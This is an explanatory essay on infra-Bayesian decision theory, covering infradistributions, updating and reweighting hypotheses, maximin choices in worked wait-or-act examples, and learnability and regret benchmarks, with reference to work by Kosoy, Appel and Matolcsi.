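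In general, the result is no longer equivalent to any credal set. If yellow pays 1/2 instead of 1, the constants become $(2/3-b)/2$, with $v_0=0$ and $v_1=2/3$, so rescaling multiplies everything by 3/2. At $b=0$ this gives a mass of 1/2 on red, none on blue, and a constant of 1/2. At $b=2/3$ it gives a mass of 1/2 on red, a mass of 1 on blue, and no constant. A payoff of 1/2 whichever colour comes up has value $1/4+1/2=3/4$ under both a-measures, and the same value for every $b$ in between. Under any credal set its value would be 1/2, because it is 1/2 under every probability distribution.

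The value is high because hedging raises the guaranteed payoff. When yellow pays 1/2, each bet on its own guarantees 1/3 overall, but flipping a coin between red and blue guarantees 1/2. After the rescaling, these guarantees become 1/2 and 3/4.

An *infradistribution* is, roughly, a closed, convex set of a-measures, rescaled so that the constant payoffs 0 and 1 have values 0 and 1. The full definition also adds every point that could never lower a worst-case value, so that different sets can't have the same values for all payoffs. Some of the added points have negative mass in places, offset by a large enough constant. Diffractor and Vanessa call this larger family of pairs *sa-measures*. In this vocabulary, a credal set is a *crisp* infradistribution. The terms have since changed, and *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* uses "supracontributions" for objects that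 go beyond credal sets.

Kosoy prefers another description that doesn't use sets. A probability distribution assigns an expected value to each payoff function, and it does so linearly, so the value of an average of two payoff functions is the average of their values. An infradistribution also assigns values to payoff functions, but the assignment only has to be monotone and concave, apart from the scaling and some continuity conditions. Monotone means that raising payoffs never lowers the value. Concave means that the average of two payoff functions has a value at least as high as the average of their values. In the last example, a bet that pays $x$ on red and $y$ on blue has the value $x/2+\min(1/2,\,y)$. Every infradistribution corresponds to exactly one such assignment of values, so one can work with whichever description is easier.

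### Reweighting the hypotheses

The agent also has to revise its prior, which is a weighted collection of infradistributions. It can update each infradistribution separately and multiply that infradistribution's weight by its own $v_1-v_0$. When each infradistribution is a single probability distribution, the expected payoff from outside $L$ cancels in $v_1-v_0$, leaving the probability of $L$, so the rule reduces to Bayes' theorem.

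For wider sets, the difference measures how much the agent can still gain or lose under that hypothesis, which depends on the payoff outside $L$. Suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 to each of two hypotheses about the urn. The wide one allows any $b$ in [0, 2/3], and the precise one assigns each colour a probability of exactly 1/3. The agent then hears that the ball is not yellow. If yellow would have paid 1, the wide hypothesis has $v_1-v_0=1$ and the precise one has 2/3, so the weight of the wide hypothesis rises to 3/5. If yellow would have paid 0, the wide hypothesis has $v_1-v_0=1/3$ and the precise one still has 2/3, so the weight of the wide hypothesis falls to 1/3. These weights are not degrees of belief in the usual sense, since they depend on what the agent stands to gain.

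If nothing the agent does can matter any more under a hypothesis, then $v_1=v_0$ and that hypothesis's weight drops to zero. The agent keeps acting on the hypotheses under which its choices still matter, provided it started with at least one.

Much of the theory of learning works without this machinery. As Kosoy pointed out on AXRP, an agent with plain credal sets can fix its whole policy in advance and never update. Gelb's introduction defines learnability using credal sets alone, for simplicity, and brings in the more general objects only in its final part, on Newcomb's problem and similar problems.

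## Worked decisions: how wide a set can be before it blocks action

Suppose an agent must choose once between waiting and acting. Waiting always gives a reward of 0.5. Acting gives a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew $p$ would act whenever $p$ was above 0.5. The infra-Bayesian agent knows only a set of values that $p$ might take, and each value is an environment.

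If the set is [0.6, 0.9], acting has a worst expected reward of 0.6, so the agent acts. If the set is [0.4, 0.95], the worst expected reward is 0.4, so the agent waits. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the second interval would use its midpoint, 0.675, and act. By waiting, the maximin agent gives up 0.45 in expectation if $p$ is 0.95, but avoids an expected loss of 0.1 if $p$ is 0.4.

Uncertainty blocks action only when the interval has values on both sides of 0.5, the value of waiting, so width alone doesn't determine the choice. The interval [0.51, 1] is wider than [0.6, 0.9] and still lets the agent act. The agent waits on the narrow interval [0.45, 0.49], but so would any Bayesian who believed that $p$ lay in that range. If waiting were worth 0.3, the agent would also act on [0.4, 0.95].

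Flipping a coin doesn't help here, although it did in the bit-guessing game. If the agent acts with probability $q$, its expected reward is $qp+(1-q)\times 0.5$. For any $q > 0$, the worst environment is the one with the lowest $p$, so the guarantee is a weighted average of the guarantees for acting and waiting. The same holds if the agent can divide its stake between the two. It stakes everything on acting if the lowest $p$ is 0.501 and nothing if it is 0.499.

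### One bad environment

The agent acts when the set is the interval [0.6, 0.9]. Suppose we add one environment in which $p$ is 0.05, perhaps because the equipment is broken. Closing the set under mixtures fills the gap, so the set becomes [0.05, 0.9]. The worst expected reward from acting drops from 0.6 to 0.05, and the agent waits.

Acting is the better choice in every environment in the original interval, but adding one environment where the equipment is broken is enough to block it. The agent may think broken equipment very unlikely, but it cannot express this because the members of a set carry no weights. Adding good environments does not help, because a larger set can never raise an action's worst case. If a modeller puts every conceivable failure into the set, the agent will therefore judge each action only by its worst conceivable failure, however unlikely.

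### The same doubt as a separate hypothesis

The modeller could instead keep [0.6, 0.9] as one hypothesis and make "the equipment is broken" another, with prior weight $w$. The agent then takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages across them, as the last section described. Waiting is still worth 0.5. Acting is worth

$$0.6(1-w)+0.05w \;=\; 0.6-0.55w,$$

which is above 0.5 when $w$ is below $2/11$, or about 0.18. With $w=0.1$, acting is worth 0.545 and the agent acts. With $w=0.2$, it is worth 0.49 and the agent waits.

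The width of the main hypothesis affects how much doubt the agent can tolerate outside it. If the lower end of the main interval is $L$, the agent acts when

$$w \;<\; \frac{L-0.5}{L-0.05}.$$

An agent that knew $p$ to be exactly 0.75 in working equipment would act if the chance that the equipment was broken was at most 36 per cent. Replacing 0.75 with the interval [0.6, 0.9] halves that limit to 18 per cent, and an interval that starts at 0.51 lowers it to about 2 per cent. So a set can be narrow enough to permit action when the equipment is known to work, while a small chance that it is broken still stops the agent from acting.

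### The meteor

Suppose next that a meteor may strike, in which case every action yields 0. If the set includes this environment along with [0.6, 0.9], acting and waiting both have a worst case of 0. The agent is then indifferent between them, even though acting is better in every environment where the choice matters.

If the meteor is a separate hypothesis with weight $m$, it adds 0 to the value of both options. Acting is then worth $0.6(1-m)$ and waiting $0.5(1-m)$, so the agent acts for any $m$ below 1. Even at $m=0.9$, acting is worth 0.06 and waiting 0.05.

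Kosoy and Appel discuss a version of this with readers of their work. A gambler is playing a bandit, and a meteor could come through the ceiling at any time. One reader wanted to leave the meteor out of the model and count only the winnings, but Kosoy and Appel's treatment doesn't require this. The agent gives 95 per cent weight to the hypothesis that the bandit behaves normally and 5 per cent to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Like the very wide hypothesis in the last section, the second hypothesis gives every policy the same worst case, so the agent behaves as if the ordinary game were certain. In the wait-or-act example, a 5 per cent weight on "anything could happen" gives 0.57 for acting and 0.475 for waiting.

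As a separate hypothesis, the meteor doesn't affect the decision, because the agent's choice makes no difference to it. The same is true of Kosoy and Appel's "meteor of bliss", after which everything is wonderful forever, since it adds the same amount to both options. Inside a set, only the bad meteor can interfere with the decision, because bliss is never the worst case.

### Doubts that favour one action

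Most real doubts are less tidy than the meteor, because something the agent does would still matter a little. Another reader pointed out that a person facing a meteor could say goodbye to their family. Suppose a third option, saying goodbye, pays 0.02 if the meteor strikes and 0.3 if it doesn't. With the meteor inside the set, goodbye guarantees 0.02 and the other options guarantee 0, so the agent says goodbye and does nothing else. With the meteor as a separate hypothesis, goodbye beats acting only if

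$$0.3(1-m)+0.02m \;>\; 0.6(1-m),$$

which requires $m$ above about 0.94. The meteor has little influence because so little is at stake under it.

The possibility of a meteor strike can still affect the choice if responding to it barely lowers the guarantee in the ordinary case. Suppose a quick phone call before acting lowers that guarantee from 0.6 to 0.599 but yields 0.02 if the meteor strikes. The agent then makes the call once $m$ is above about 5 per cent, which seems sensible.

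A more worrying case arises when the harm that nature can do depends on how much energy is available. A pessimistic agent might then burn the energy so that it can't be used against the agent. Suppose normal behaviour gives a reward of 1 in an ordinary world but guarantees only 0 in a hostile world of this kind, while burning the energy gives 0.2 in both. If both worlds are in one set, the agent burns the energy, because that guarantees 0.2 rather than 0. If the hostile world is a separate hypothesis with weight $m$, normal behaviour is worth $1-m$, and the agent burns the energy only when $m$ is above 0.8. Appel and Kosoy give the general condition under which the agent behaves normally: the probability of the ordinary world, times what burning would lose there, must exceed the probability of the hostile world, times what burning would gain there.

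The prior matters most for hypotheses under which only one particular action avoids ruin. Let one hypothesis, with weight $u$, pay 1 for acting and 0 for waiting, and let another, with weight $v$, do the reverse. The rest of the weight stays on [0.6, 0.9]. If $u$ and $v$ are equal, their effects cancel and the agent acts. If $u$ is 0.01 and $v$ is 0.12, acting is worth 0.532 and waiting 0.555, so the agent waits. Separating the hypotheses keeps any one of them from automatically blocking action, but the agent needs reasonable weights for strange threats. A Bayesian agent has the same difficulty, and infra-Bayesianism doesn't remove it.

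### Which doubts go inside a set

The choice between these models can look arbitrary. Suppose an agent considers three environments, in which $p$ is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05, with weights 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. If the agent merges some of them into one set, that set gets their combined weight. Waiting is worth 0.5 however the agent groups them.

| Hypotheses | Value of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| {0.9}, {0.6}, {0.05} | 0.68 | Act |
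| {0.9, 0.6}, {0.05} | 0.545 | Act |
| {0.9}, {0.6, 0.05} | 0.43 | Wait |
| {0.9, 0.05}, {0.6} | 0.30 | Wait |
| {0.9, 0.6, 0.05} | 0.05 | Wait |

Every row uses the same environments and weights. Only the grouping differs, and it changes both the value of acting and the decision. The first row is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and the last is maximin over all the environments. Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing how to group the environments.

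Kosoy has a principle for deciding what belongs inside a set and what should be a separate hypothesis. Suppose we start with a prior over complete descriptions of the world, most of them far too complex to compute with. We then replace each description with a simpler set that contains it, and give the set that description's weight. The set covers the details that the agent can't model. In the example, working equipment's chance of success might depend on temperature, wear and many other things in a way the agent can't calculate, though it knows the chance lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Those details belong inside the set. "The equipment is broken" gets its own hypothesis because it is a simple alternative that the agent can state and weigh.

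This explains where the division comes from but doesn't determine it uniquely, because the modeller still has to choose how much detail to discard. The interval [0.05, 0.9] also contains the complicated truth about working equipment, but it is less informative, and an agent that used it would wait.

A set can also include a doubt but limit its probability. Suppose the main hypothesis allows a meteor but caps its chance at 1 per cent. The worst case is then a 1 per cent chance of a meteor with $p=0.6$. Acting guarantees $0.99\times0.6=0.594$ and waiting $0.99\times0.5=0.495$, so the agent acts. The same approach works for the broken equipment. If the agent knows only that the weight $w$ is between 0.05 and 0.15, the worst case for acting is $0.6-0.55\times0.15$, or about 0.52, and it acts. If the range goes up to 0.3, the worst case is 0.435 and it waits.

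### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

One reader objected to worst-case reasoning because worst cases can be arbitrarily far from average ones. He could have a stroke in the next few seconds, for example, but nobody chooses policies by how they would turn out in that event. Kosoy and Appel reply that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only of what is "not only unknown but unknowable". The agent has a prior over many hypotheses, one of which can put an upper bound on the chance of a stroke, and it can learn that this bound holds.

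The reply is persuasive about strokes, but it depends on the agent having such a hypothesis. If every hypothesis it holds leaves strokes unrestricted, the weights can't help, because the stroke is the worst case under all of them. There are many such dangers, and a hypothesis that bounded each one separately would start to look like the detailed world model that the theory was meant to do without.

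A related problem concerns harms the agent can't see. Suppose the agent thinks that the badness of $n$ identical copies of one person's suffering grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so that further copies add less and less. Its hypothesis leaves the unobserved parts of the universe open, and the worst case is that they already contain a million copies. One more copy then adds only

$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}001}-\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}\;\approx\;0.0005,$$

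so the agent will create it in exchange for a benefit of 0.001. If no copies existed, the cost would be 1. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory to agents that are part of the physical world, this leads to the *monotonicity principle*: the agent acts as though no event had negative value. Kosoy accepts that this is a serious problem. She also points out that it follows only if the hypotheses allow anything to be simulated somewhere. Here too a separate hypothesis with no hidden copies would restore the ordinary choice, even at a small weight. But the physicalist theory leaves the matter open on purpose, because doing so gives its hypotheses mathematical properties that Kosoy conjectures are important for learning.

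The agent could instead use the best case within a set, or something in between. An optimist with the set [0.05, 0.9] would value acting at 0.9 and act. If $p$ were really 0.05, its expected payoff would be 0.05, and it would have had no reason from its calculation to expect so little. Kosoy defends maximin because it comes with a guarantee, and best-case reasoning has nothing comparable. On AXRP she noted that maximin makes the theory trivially optimal in zero-sum games, where the opponent really does want the agent to lose.

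The guarantee covers only the environments in the set. An agent that leaves 0.05 out of its set acts with a guarantee of 0.6, but that guarantee does not hold if the equipment is broken. A wide set may block action, but narrowing it may exclude the true environment.

Minimax regret is a less pessimistic rule. For each environment, it measures how much less an action pays than the best action there, and it selects the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. On [0.4, 0.95], acting falls short by at most 0.1 and waiting by as much as 0.45, so an agent that has to pick one or the other acts. On [0.05, 0.9], the largest shortfalls are 0.45 for acting and 0.4 for waiting, so the agent waits. Including a meteor in the set doesn't change the choice, because every action pays 0 in that environment and none falls short.

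Kosoy answers that minimax regret reduces to maximin if the hypotheses can depend on the agent's utility function. One can do this with the constants from the last section, by giving each environment a constant equal to 1 minus the best expected reward available in it. On [0.4, 0.95], acting then has a worst value of 0.9 and waiting a worst value of 0.55, each equal to 1 minus that option's largest shortfall. The maximin formula can therefore accommodate the milder rule, so the formula alone doesn't determine how cautious an agent should be. Similarly, Kosoy has described an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, virtually any guarantee one might want corresponds to some infra-Bayesian hypothesis.

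Constants can also soften the sudden switch from staking everything to staking nothing. Kosoy showed this with a bet on two outcomes, and it works here too. We can return $p=0.05$, the broken-equipment case, to the set with [0.6, 0.9] and give it a constant of 0.2. If the agent puts a share $q$ of its stake on acting, its worst value is the smaller of $0.5+0.1q$, from $p=0.6$, and $0.7-0.45q$, from the broken equipment. The worst value is highest where these are equal, at $q=4/11$, so the agent puts about 36 per cent of its stake on acting. In effect, it still guards against broken equipment, but requires 0.2 less value there than in the other environments.

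The weights are a prior over hypotheses, and the remaining objection is that the theory was supposed to manage without one. But the agent avoids only a prior over what lies inside each set. Kosoy said openly on AXRP that the theory "works just like Bayesianism in the sense that you have a prior over hypotheses".

She also reads the weights as a way of distributing protection among the hypotheses. With a weight of 0.1 on broken equipment, the agent acts. Its shortfall from the maximin value is 0 under the main hypothesis and 0.45 under the other, or 0.045 on average. This average limits the shortfall under a hypothesis with weight $\zeta$ to at most $0.045/\zeta$. The limit is 0.05 for the main hypothesis, which has weight 0.9, and 0.45 for broken equipment, which is the loss the agent actually risks. On this reading the weights needn't be accurate probabilities, but somebody still has to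 choose them, and in a single decision that choice can determine what the agent does.

### What a single decision leaves open

A calculation of this kind can prove that a given model leads to a given choice. One example is enough to show that a set can block an action most of its members favour, or that a very wide hypothesis can still allow an agent to act. The calculation can't show that the actual $p$ lies in the set, or that 0.1 was a reasonable weight for broken equipment. Kosoy developed the theory with AI in mind, and said on AXRP that she was "actually not sure" how it would apply to human habits such as calibrating beliefs and making bets.

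If the agent chooses only once, a fixed but unknown chance also has the same worst case as one that nature can choose anew each round. On the interval [0.4, 0.95], that worst case is 0.4.

Repetition can reverse a choice. With a weight of 0.2 on broken equipment, the agent waits if it chooses only once. Suppose instead that it faces the same choice 100 times and sees whether each attempt succeeds, and that the equipment is broken either in every round or in none. It could act in the first ten rounds, then keep acting if at least three attempts succeeded and otherwise wait, since fewer than three successes would suggest broken equipment. Under the prior-weighted rule, this policy is worth about 57 in total, against 50 for always waiting. But if $p=0.05$ is a member of the main set, $p$ can be 0.05 in all 100 rounds. The trial policy then guarantees only about 45, and no policy guarantees more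 than the 50 from waiting.

General theorems are needed to establish how much an agent with many hypotheses can learn from such trials, and these are harder to find than examples. In 2023, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* described the general guarantees then provable for infra-Bayesian learners as "pretty weak", though its author thought it plausible that the theory was getting closer to the problem.

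## What it means to learn a class of set-valued hypotheses

An agent that faces the wait-or-act choice thousands of times has time to experiment. To measure how well it learns, we need a benchmark that doesn't assume a single true environment. Infra-Bayesian theory uses the maximin value of a hypothesis, the most that any policy can guarantee under it. A policy's regret against the hypothesis is the amount by which its guarantee falls short of this value.

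With an infinite horizon and discount factor $\gamma$, a policy $\pi$ guarantees

$$V_H^\gamma(\pi)\;=\;\min_{e\in H}\;\mathbb{E}_{e,\pi}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

under a hypothesis $H$, and its regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,H)\;=\;\max_{\pi'}V_H^\gamma(\pi')-V_H^\gamma(\pi).$$

A hypothesis class is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each $\gamma$, whose regret against every hypothesis in the class goes to zero as $\gamma$ goes to 1. The policy can depend on $\gamma$, because an agent with a longer future can experiment for longer, but not on the hypothesis, because the agent doesn't know which one holds.

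For a finite horizon, Appel and Kosoy use the corresponding total. Take a robust bandit, in which each arm $a$ has a credal set $K(a)$ of outcomes, and let $v_H=\max_a\min_{P\in K(a)}\mathbb{E}_P[r]$ be its maximin value per round. Then

$$R_T(\pi,H)\;=\;\max_{e\in H}\Big(T\,v_H-\mathbb{E}_{e,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big),$$

and learnability means that $R_T/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. (Power-law learnability, a stricter standard, also requires $R_T$ to grow no faster than some power of $T$ below 1.) If every $K(a)$ contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary regret of a bandit player.

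### Several true hypotheses at once

If the actual environment $e$ belongs to $H$, the agent expects at least $T\,v_H-R_T(\pi,H)$. This holds for every true hypothesis at the same time, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{e,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{H\ni e}\big(T\,v_H-R_T(\pi,H)\big).$$

An agent with low regret on the whole class therefore earns at least roughly the highest maximin value among the true hypotheses, even if it doesn't work out which ones are true.

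Suppose waiting pays 0.5, acting succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent has two hypotheses. The narrow one confines $p$ to [0.6, 1] and has a maximin value of 0.6. The wide one allows any $p$ in [0, 1] and has a maximin value of 0.5, which the agent gets by waiting. The actual $p$ is 0.8 in every round, so both hypotheses are true.

Over 10,000 rounds, the agent could act as long as it has at least $0.6n-200$ successes after $n$ attempts, and wait in every remaining round if it ever falls below that. If the narrow hypothesis holds, the chance of ever giving up is below 0.0004 by a standard concentration inequality, and the expected loss from giving up by mistake is less than half a unit of reward out of 6,000. Under the wide hypothesis, the worst case is that nature makes every attempt fail. The agent then gives up after 334 attempts, having lost 167 compared with waiting, which is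 less than 0.02 a round. Nature could keep the agent acting for longer by letting some attempts succeed, but the agent would collect the reward from those successes.

The wide hypothesis gives the agent no guidance on how to act, but it doesn't restrict the agent either. The same applies to the agent that refused to pay 45 cents for tickets on the odd bits. If it also had a hypothesis under which each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.6, it could buy some tickets and stop if it kept losing.

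When $p$ is 0.8, the rule earns about 8,000, but low regret on these two hypotheses guarantees only about 6,000, because another policy also has low regret on both and earns only that much. This policy waits whenever its total reward is above 0.6 per round so far, acts otherwise, and stops acting permanently if the total ever falls 200 below that level. When $p$ is 0.8, it acts only about a third of the time and averages $0.8/3+0.5\times2/3=0.6$ per round. To rule this policy out, the class needs a more informative true hypothesis, such as $p\in[0.79,1]$, which would raise the guarantee to 0.79 per round.

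### From finite classes to countable ones

Some general facts about learnability carry over from single environments to sets with the same proofs. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives three, the first being that a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is. To prove this, list the hypotheses as $H_1, H_2, \dots$ and take, for each $N$, a family of policies that learns the first $N$. At a given $\gamma$, the agent uses the family with the largest $N$ for which regret is below $1/N$ on each of those $N$ hypotheses. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, that $N$ grows without limit, so every hypothesis is eventually included and the regret on it tends to 0.

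The second fact concerns an agent with a prior that gives each $H_i$ a weight $\zeta_i$ above zero. Regret is never negative, so

$$\zeta_i\,\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,H_i)\;\le\;\sum_j \zeta_j\,\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,H_j).$$

If the weighted sum on the right goes to zero, so does the regret against each hypothesis. The converse also holds. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten hypotheses have more than 99.9 per cent of the weight, and since regret can't exceed 1, all the others together add less than 0.001 to the sum. Taking more than ten hypotheses in the first group makes that remainder as small as we like.

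A prior-optimal policy therefore learns any learnable countable class. Some family of policies makes the weighted sum tend to zero, and the prior-optimal policy has the smallest weighted sum at each $\gamma$, so its sum also tends to zero. The agent can use the weighted rule from the earlier sections.

The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Under the weights above, the twentieth hypothesis has a weight of about one in a million. To conclude that regret against it is below 0.01, we would need a weighted sum below one in a hundred million. The prior-optimal policy is also usually too hard to compute, so Matolcsi prefers theorems about every policy with low regret.

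### Why finitely many arms are easy

With finitely many arms, every class of robust bandits is learnable. In Matolcsi's proof, the agent pulls the arm with the best average reward so far and tries the others less and less often, but never stops trying them. Let $a^*$ be the arm with the highest worst-case reward, and call that reward $v_H$. Whatever nature does within the hypothesis, the average reward of $a^*$ eventually stays above $v_H$ or only slightly below it. The agent therefore prefers another arm only if its average is at least as high.

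Nature can try to deceive the agent, but to do so it has to give the agent extra reward first. Suppose $v_H$ is 0.6 and nature makes another arm give a reward of 1 for 1,000 rounds and then 0. The agent keeps pulling that arm until its average reward falls to 0.6, which takes about 667 more rounds. By then the agent has earned 1,000 in about 1,667 rounds, which is 0.6 per round.

A reduction to *adversarial bandits* leads to the same conclusion and gives a rate. In an adversarial bandit, an opponent sets the arms' rewards afresh in each round. Exp3, a standard algorithm for this problem, picks arms at random and gives more probability to arms with a higher estimated total. It divides each observed reward by the probability with which it chose that arm, so that the estimates are right on average even though it sees only one arm per round. Let $\mu_t(a)$ be arm $a$'s expected reward in round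 $t$, given the history. For every fixed arm $a$, Exp3 guarantees

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mu_t(a)\Big]-C\sqrt{kT\log k}$$

for $k$ arms and some constant $C$. Under the hypothesis $H$, the arm $a^*$ has $\mu_t(a^*)\ge v_H$ in every round, so the first term on the right is at least $T\,v_H$ when $a=a^*$. Regret against $H$ is therefore at most $C\sqrt{kT\log k}$.

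Exp3 does not use the hypotheses, so this bound covers all robust bandits with $k$ arms, even though there are uncountably many. In this setting, neither wide credal sets nor a large class can prevent learning. Width matters only because it lowers $v_H$. With infinitely many arms, the bound is useless, and an agent has to use the results from each arm to learn about the others.

### Traps

A bad choice in a bandit affects the reward in only one round, but learning can fail when a bad choice loses all later reward. The usual example has two environments. In the first, choosing X in the first round leads to Heaven, with a reward of 1 in every round, and choosing Y leads to Hell, with a reward of 0 in every round. In the second, the effects of X and Y are swapped. A policy that chooses X with probability $q$ has a regret of $1-q$ in the first environment and $q$ in the second. These add up to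 1 for every $\gamma$, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, and the class isn't learnable.

Each environment is also a hypothesis with one member, so an infra-Bayesian class that contains both of these hypotheses isn't learnable either. Adding hypotheses with more members doesn't make the class learnable, because the agent still needs low regret on the original two.

Merging the two environments into a single hypothesis makes the class learnable, but only by lowering the benchmark. The best guaranteed value is then 1/2, and a policy achieves it with no regret by flipping a coin whose outcome can't influence the choice of environment. Any class with only one hypothesis is learnable in the same trivial way. If that hypothesis contains every environment, the maximin value may be 0, in which case every policy learns the class. So a theorem that a class is learnable is useful only if the maximin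 values in the class are high enough to be useful guarantees.

When actions have lasting effects, an agent can learn if it can always recover. Matolcsi reports a theorem of Kosoy's about hypotheses that have finitely many states, some of which may be hidden, and a credal set over next states for each state and action. A class of such hypotheses is learnable if each is *communicating*, meaning that the agent has a way to get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever nature does within the credal sets.

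Whether this condition holds can depend on the width of the sets. Suppose the agent is in a room, and each time it tries the door handle, the door opens with a probability in [0.01, 0.5]. At worst, it needs 100 attempts on average, which is a negligible part of a long enough lifetime. If the interval is [0, 0.5], the probability can be 0 on every attempt, so the agent may never get out.

The real world has many traps, most obviously death. As Matolcsi points out, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do about them. The prior-weighted rule still selects an action. For example, if the agent gives the first Heaven-or-Hell environment a weight of 0.7, it chooses X. But if the prior is misleading, the agent finds out only after it is in the trap.

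### Maximin or the best policy in hindsight

Exp3 competes with the best fixed arm in hindsight, whose reward is never less than the maximin value and is often higher. If $p$ is 0.8 throughout the wait-or-act problem, the hindsight benchmark is 0.8, while the maximin value is 0.6. Appel and Kosoy justify using the weaker maximin benchmark in infra-Bayesian theory with a theorem from reinforcement learning, where the hindsight benchmark can be impossible to meet.

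The theorem comes from Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*. An agent plays $T$ episodes of $m$ steps each against an opponent whose actions it can't see. The agent and the opponent jointly determine the next state and the reward. For any learning algorithm, there is a game with at most two states per step, two actions for the agent and four for the opponent in which regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight is at least of order

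$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^m\,T},\;T\big\}.$$

The proof uses a kind of combination lock. At each step, one of the agent's two actions keeps it on the path to a prize and the other takes it off. The combination stays the same in every episode, but the opponent randomly shuffles the state labels each time. The labels look random to the agent whether or not it is on the path, so its only useful feedback is the reward at the end, which it gets only if all $m$ actions were right. This is as hard as a bandit with $2^m$ arms, only one of which is good. With 20 steps there are 1,048,576 combinations, and over 10,000 episodes the bound is of order $T$, so the agent's regret is a fixed share of the maximum.

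The maximin benchmark avoids this result because the opponent could withhold the prize in every episode, so the maximin value doesn't include it. An agent that never opens the lock therefore has no regret. Tian and colleagues obtained regret of order $T^{2/3}$ against this benchmark, up to logarithmic factors. The easier benchmark makes learning possible, but an agent that meets it may miss a prize that was available in every episode.

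Some benchmarks lie between the ordinary maximin value and the hindsight benchmark. In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) define *empirical Nash-value regret*, which uses the maximin value of a game where the opponent may choose, in each state, only among the strategies it used in that state during the $T$ episodes. In the wait-or-act problem, this benchmark is 0.8 if nature used $p=0.8$ in every round. If nature used 0.8 in half the rounds and 0.6 in the other half, the benchmark is 0.6, while acting throughout would have earned 0.7 on average. The benchmark is never below the ordinary maximin value, and it equals the hindsight benchmark when the opponent never changes strategy.

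Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against a fixed opponent and $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case. Later that year, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) reduced the worst case to order $\sqrt{T}$ in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*. The new algorithm is far from practical because it stores a weight for every candidate table of future losses. With ten states, ten steps and 1,000 episodes, there can be about $10^{40}$ tables.

 

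Liu and colleagues point out in the first of the two papers that Appel and Kosoy's benchmark is lower than all of these, because it lets nature respond to the agent's current action. In matching pennies, a player who mixes evenly and moves at the same time as the opponent wins half the rounds. If the opponent can see the move first, the player's maximin value is zero. A regret bound against the lower value therefore doesn't imply a bound against the higher value.

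### What an agent may do with good luck

A regret bound limits only how far an agent can fall below its benchmark. If the environment is more favorable than the agent's hypotheses guarantee, the agent can forgo the extra reward and still satisfy the bound, as the lazy policy did when $p$ was 0.8. This is the core of Matolcsi's criticism of infra-Bayesian learning.

His illustration is an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand and has no model of anything else. On a bad day, with rain and a stubbed toe, events match the worst case and the agent avoids the stove. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. If this good luck is worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, it does better than its worst case even if it touches the stove, so the bound no longer rules out touching it.

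More informative hypotheses can rule out the flawed policy that plays Y as long as the observations follow a particular pattern, here a 1 at every square-free position. Each observed 1 adds 2 to the loss, and playing Y adds 1. Suppose the class includes the hypothesis that every bit at a position divisible by 4 or 9 is 0, with the other bits left open. Those other bits make up two thirds of the sequence, so an agent that always plays X loses at most $2\times2/3\approx1.33$ a round under this hypothesis. The square-free sequence is consistent with the hypothesis, and about 61 per cent of its bits are 1, so nature can make the flawed agent lose $2\times0.61+1\approx2.22$ a round. The flawed policy therefore has a regret of at least 0.88 a round, and no policy that learns the class can have this flaw.

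The hypothesis doesn't describe the sequence exactly. The 0s it leaves unexplained take up about 6 per cent of positions and reduce the agent's loss by only about 0.12 a round, much less than the 1 it loses by playing Y. In the earlier alternating example, the unexplained 0s reduced the loss by a full 1 a round, which hid the loss from playing Y. Matolcsi thinks the main hope of the theory is that a class small enough for the agent to handle might still come close enough to every environment it is likely to meet.

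He doubts that such a class is easy to find. One proposal is to combine "the stove always burns" with a limit on the average loss from everything else, and to include hypotheses with many different limits in the class. But the average has to be taken over some number of rounds. If a hypothesis requires some good observations in every 100 rounds, an environment whose runs of good and bad observations keep getting longer will eventually violate it. The same is true for any other fixed number.

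A limit on the average over the agent's whole life would have to depend on $\gamma$, and the definition of learnability doesn't allow hypotheses to change with $\gamma$, for good reason. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, the stove burns the agent for half the agent's life and then turns things to gold. The agent can test this only by spending half its life touching the stove, however long it lives. If the number of burns grew only like the square root of the agent's lifespan, the test would take about 32 rounds of a 1,000-round life and a smaller share of a longer one, so a class of such hypotheses might still be learnable.

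Choosing the prior-optimal policy doesn't remove every problem either. In Matolcsi's infra-Bayesian version of the Morse-code example, the prior favours hypotheses under which nature must send a message promising good observations if the agent plays Y, and must then keep the promise. No other hypothesis with much weight requires such messages. If nature were free to choose the bits, it could have done more harm by showing only 1s than by sending the message. Under the hypotheses that leave nature free, this history is therefore better than the worst case, so they give the agent little reason to avoid Y. The agent then acts on the promise, as the Bayesian agent did.

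A prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent this, but Matolcsi notes that it might also prevent the classical version, so the example doesn't clearly favour either theory. He considers the guarantees weak because they depend on the class of hypotheses. He thinks infra-Bayesianism does better than classical theory, which needs a full model of the environment, but that it probably still needs a very broad class of very detailed hypotheses. He doubts that anyone will get meaningful results about which classes are realistic.

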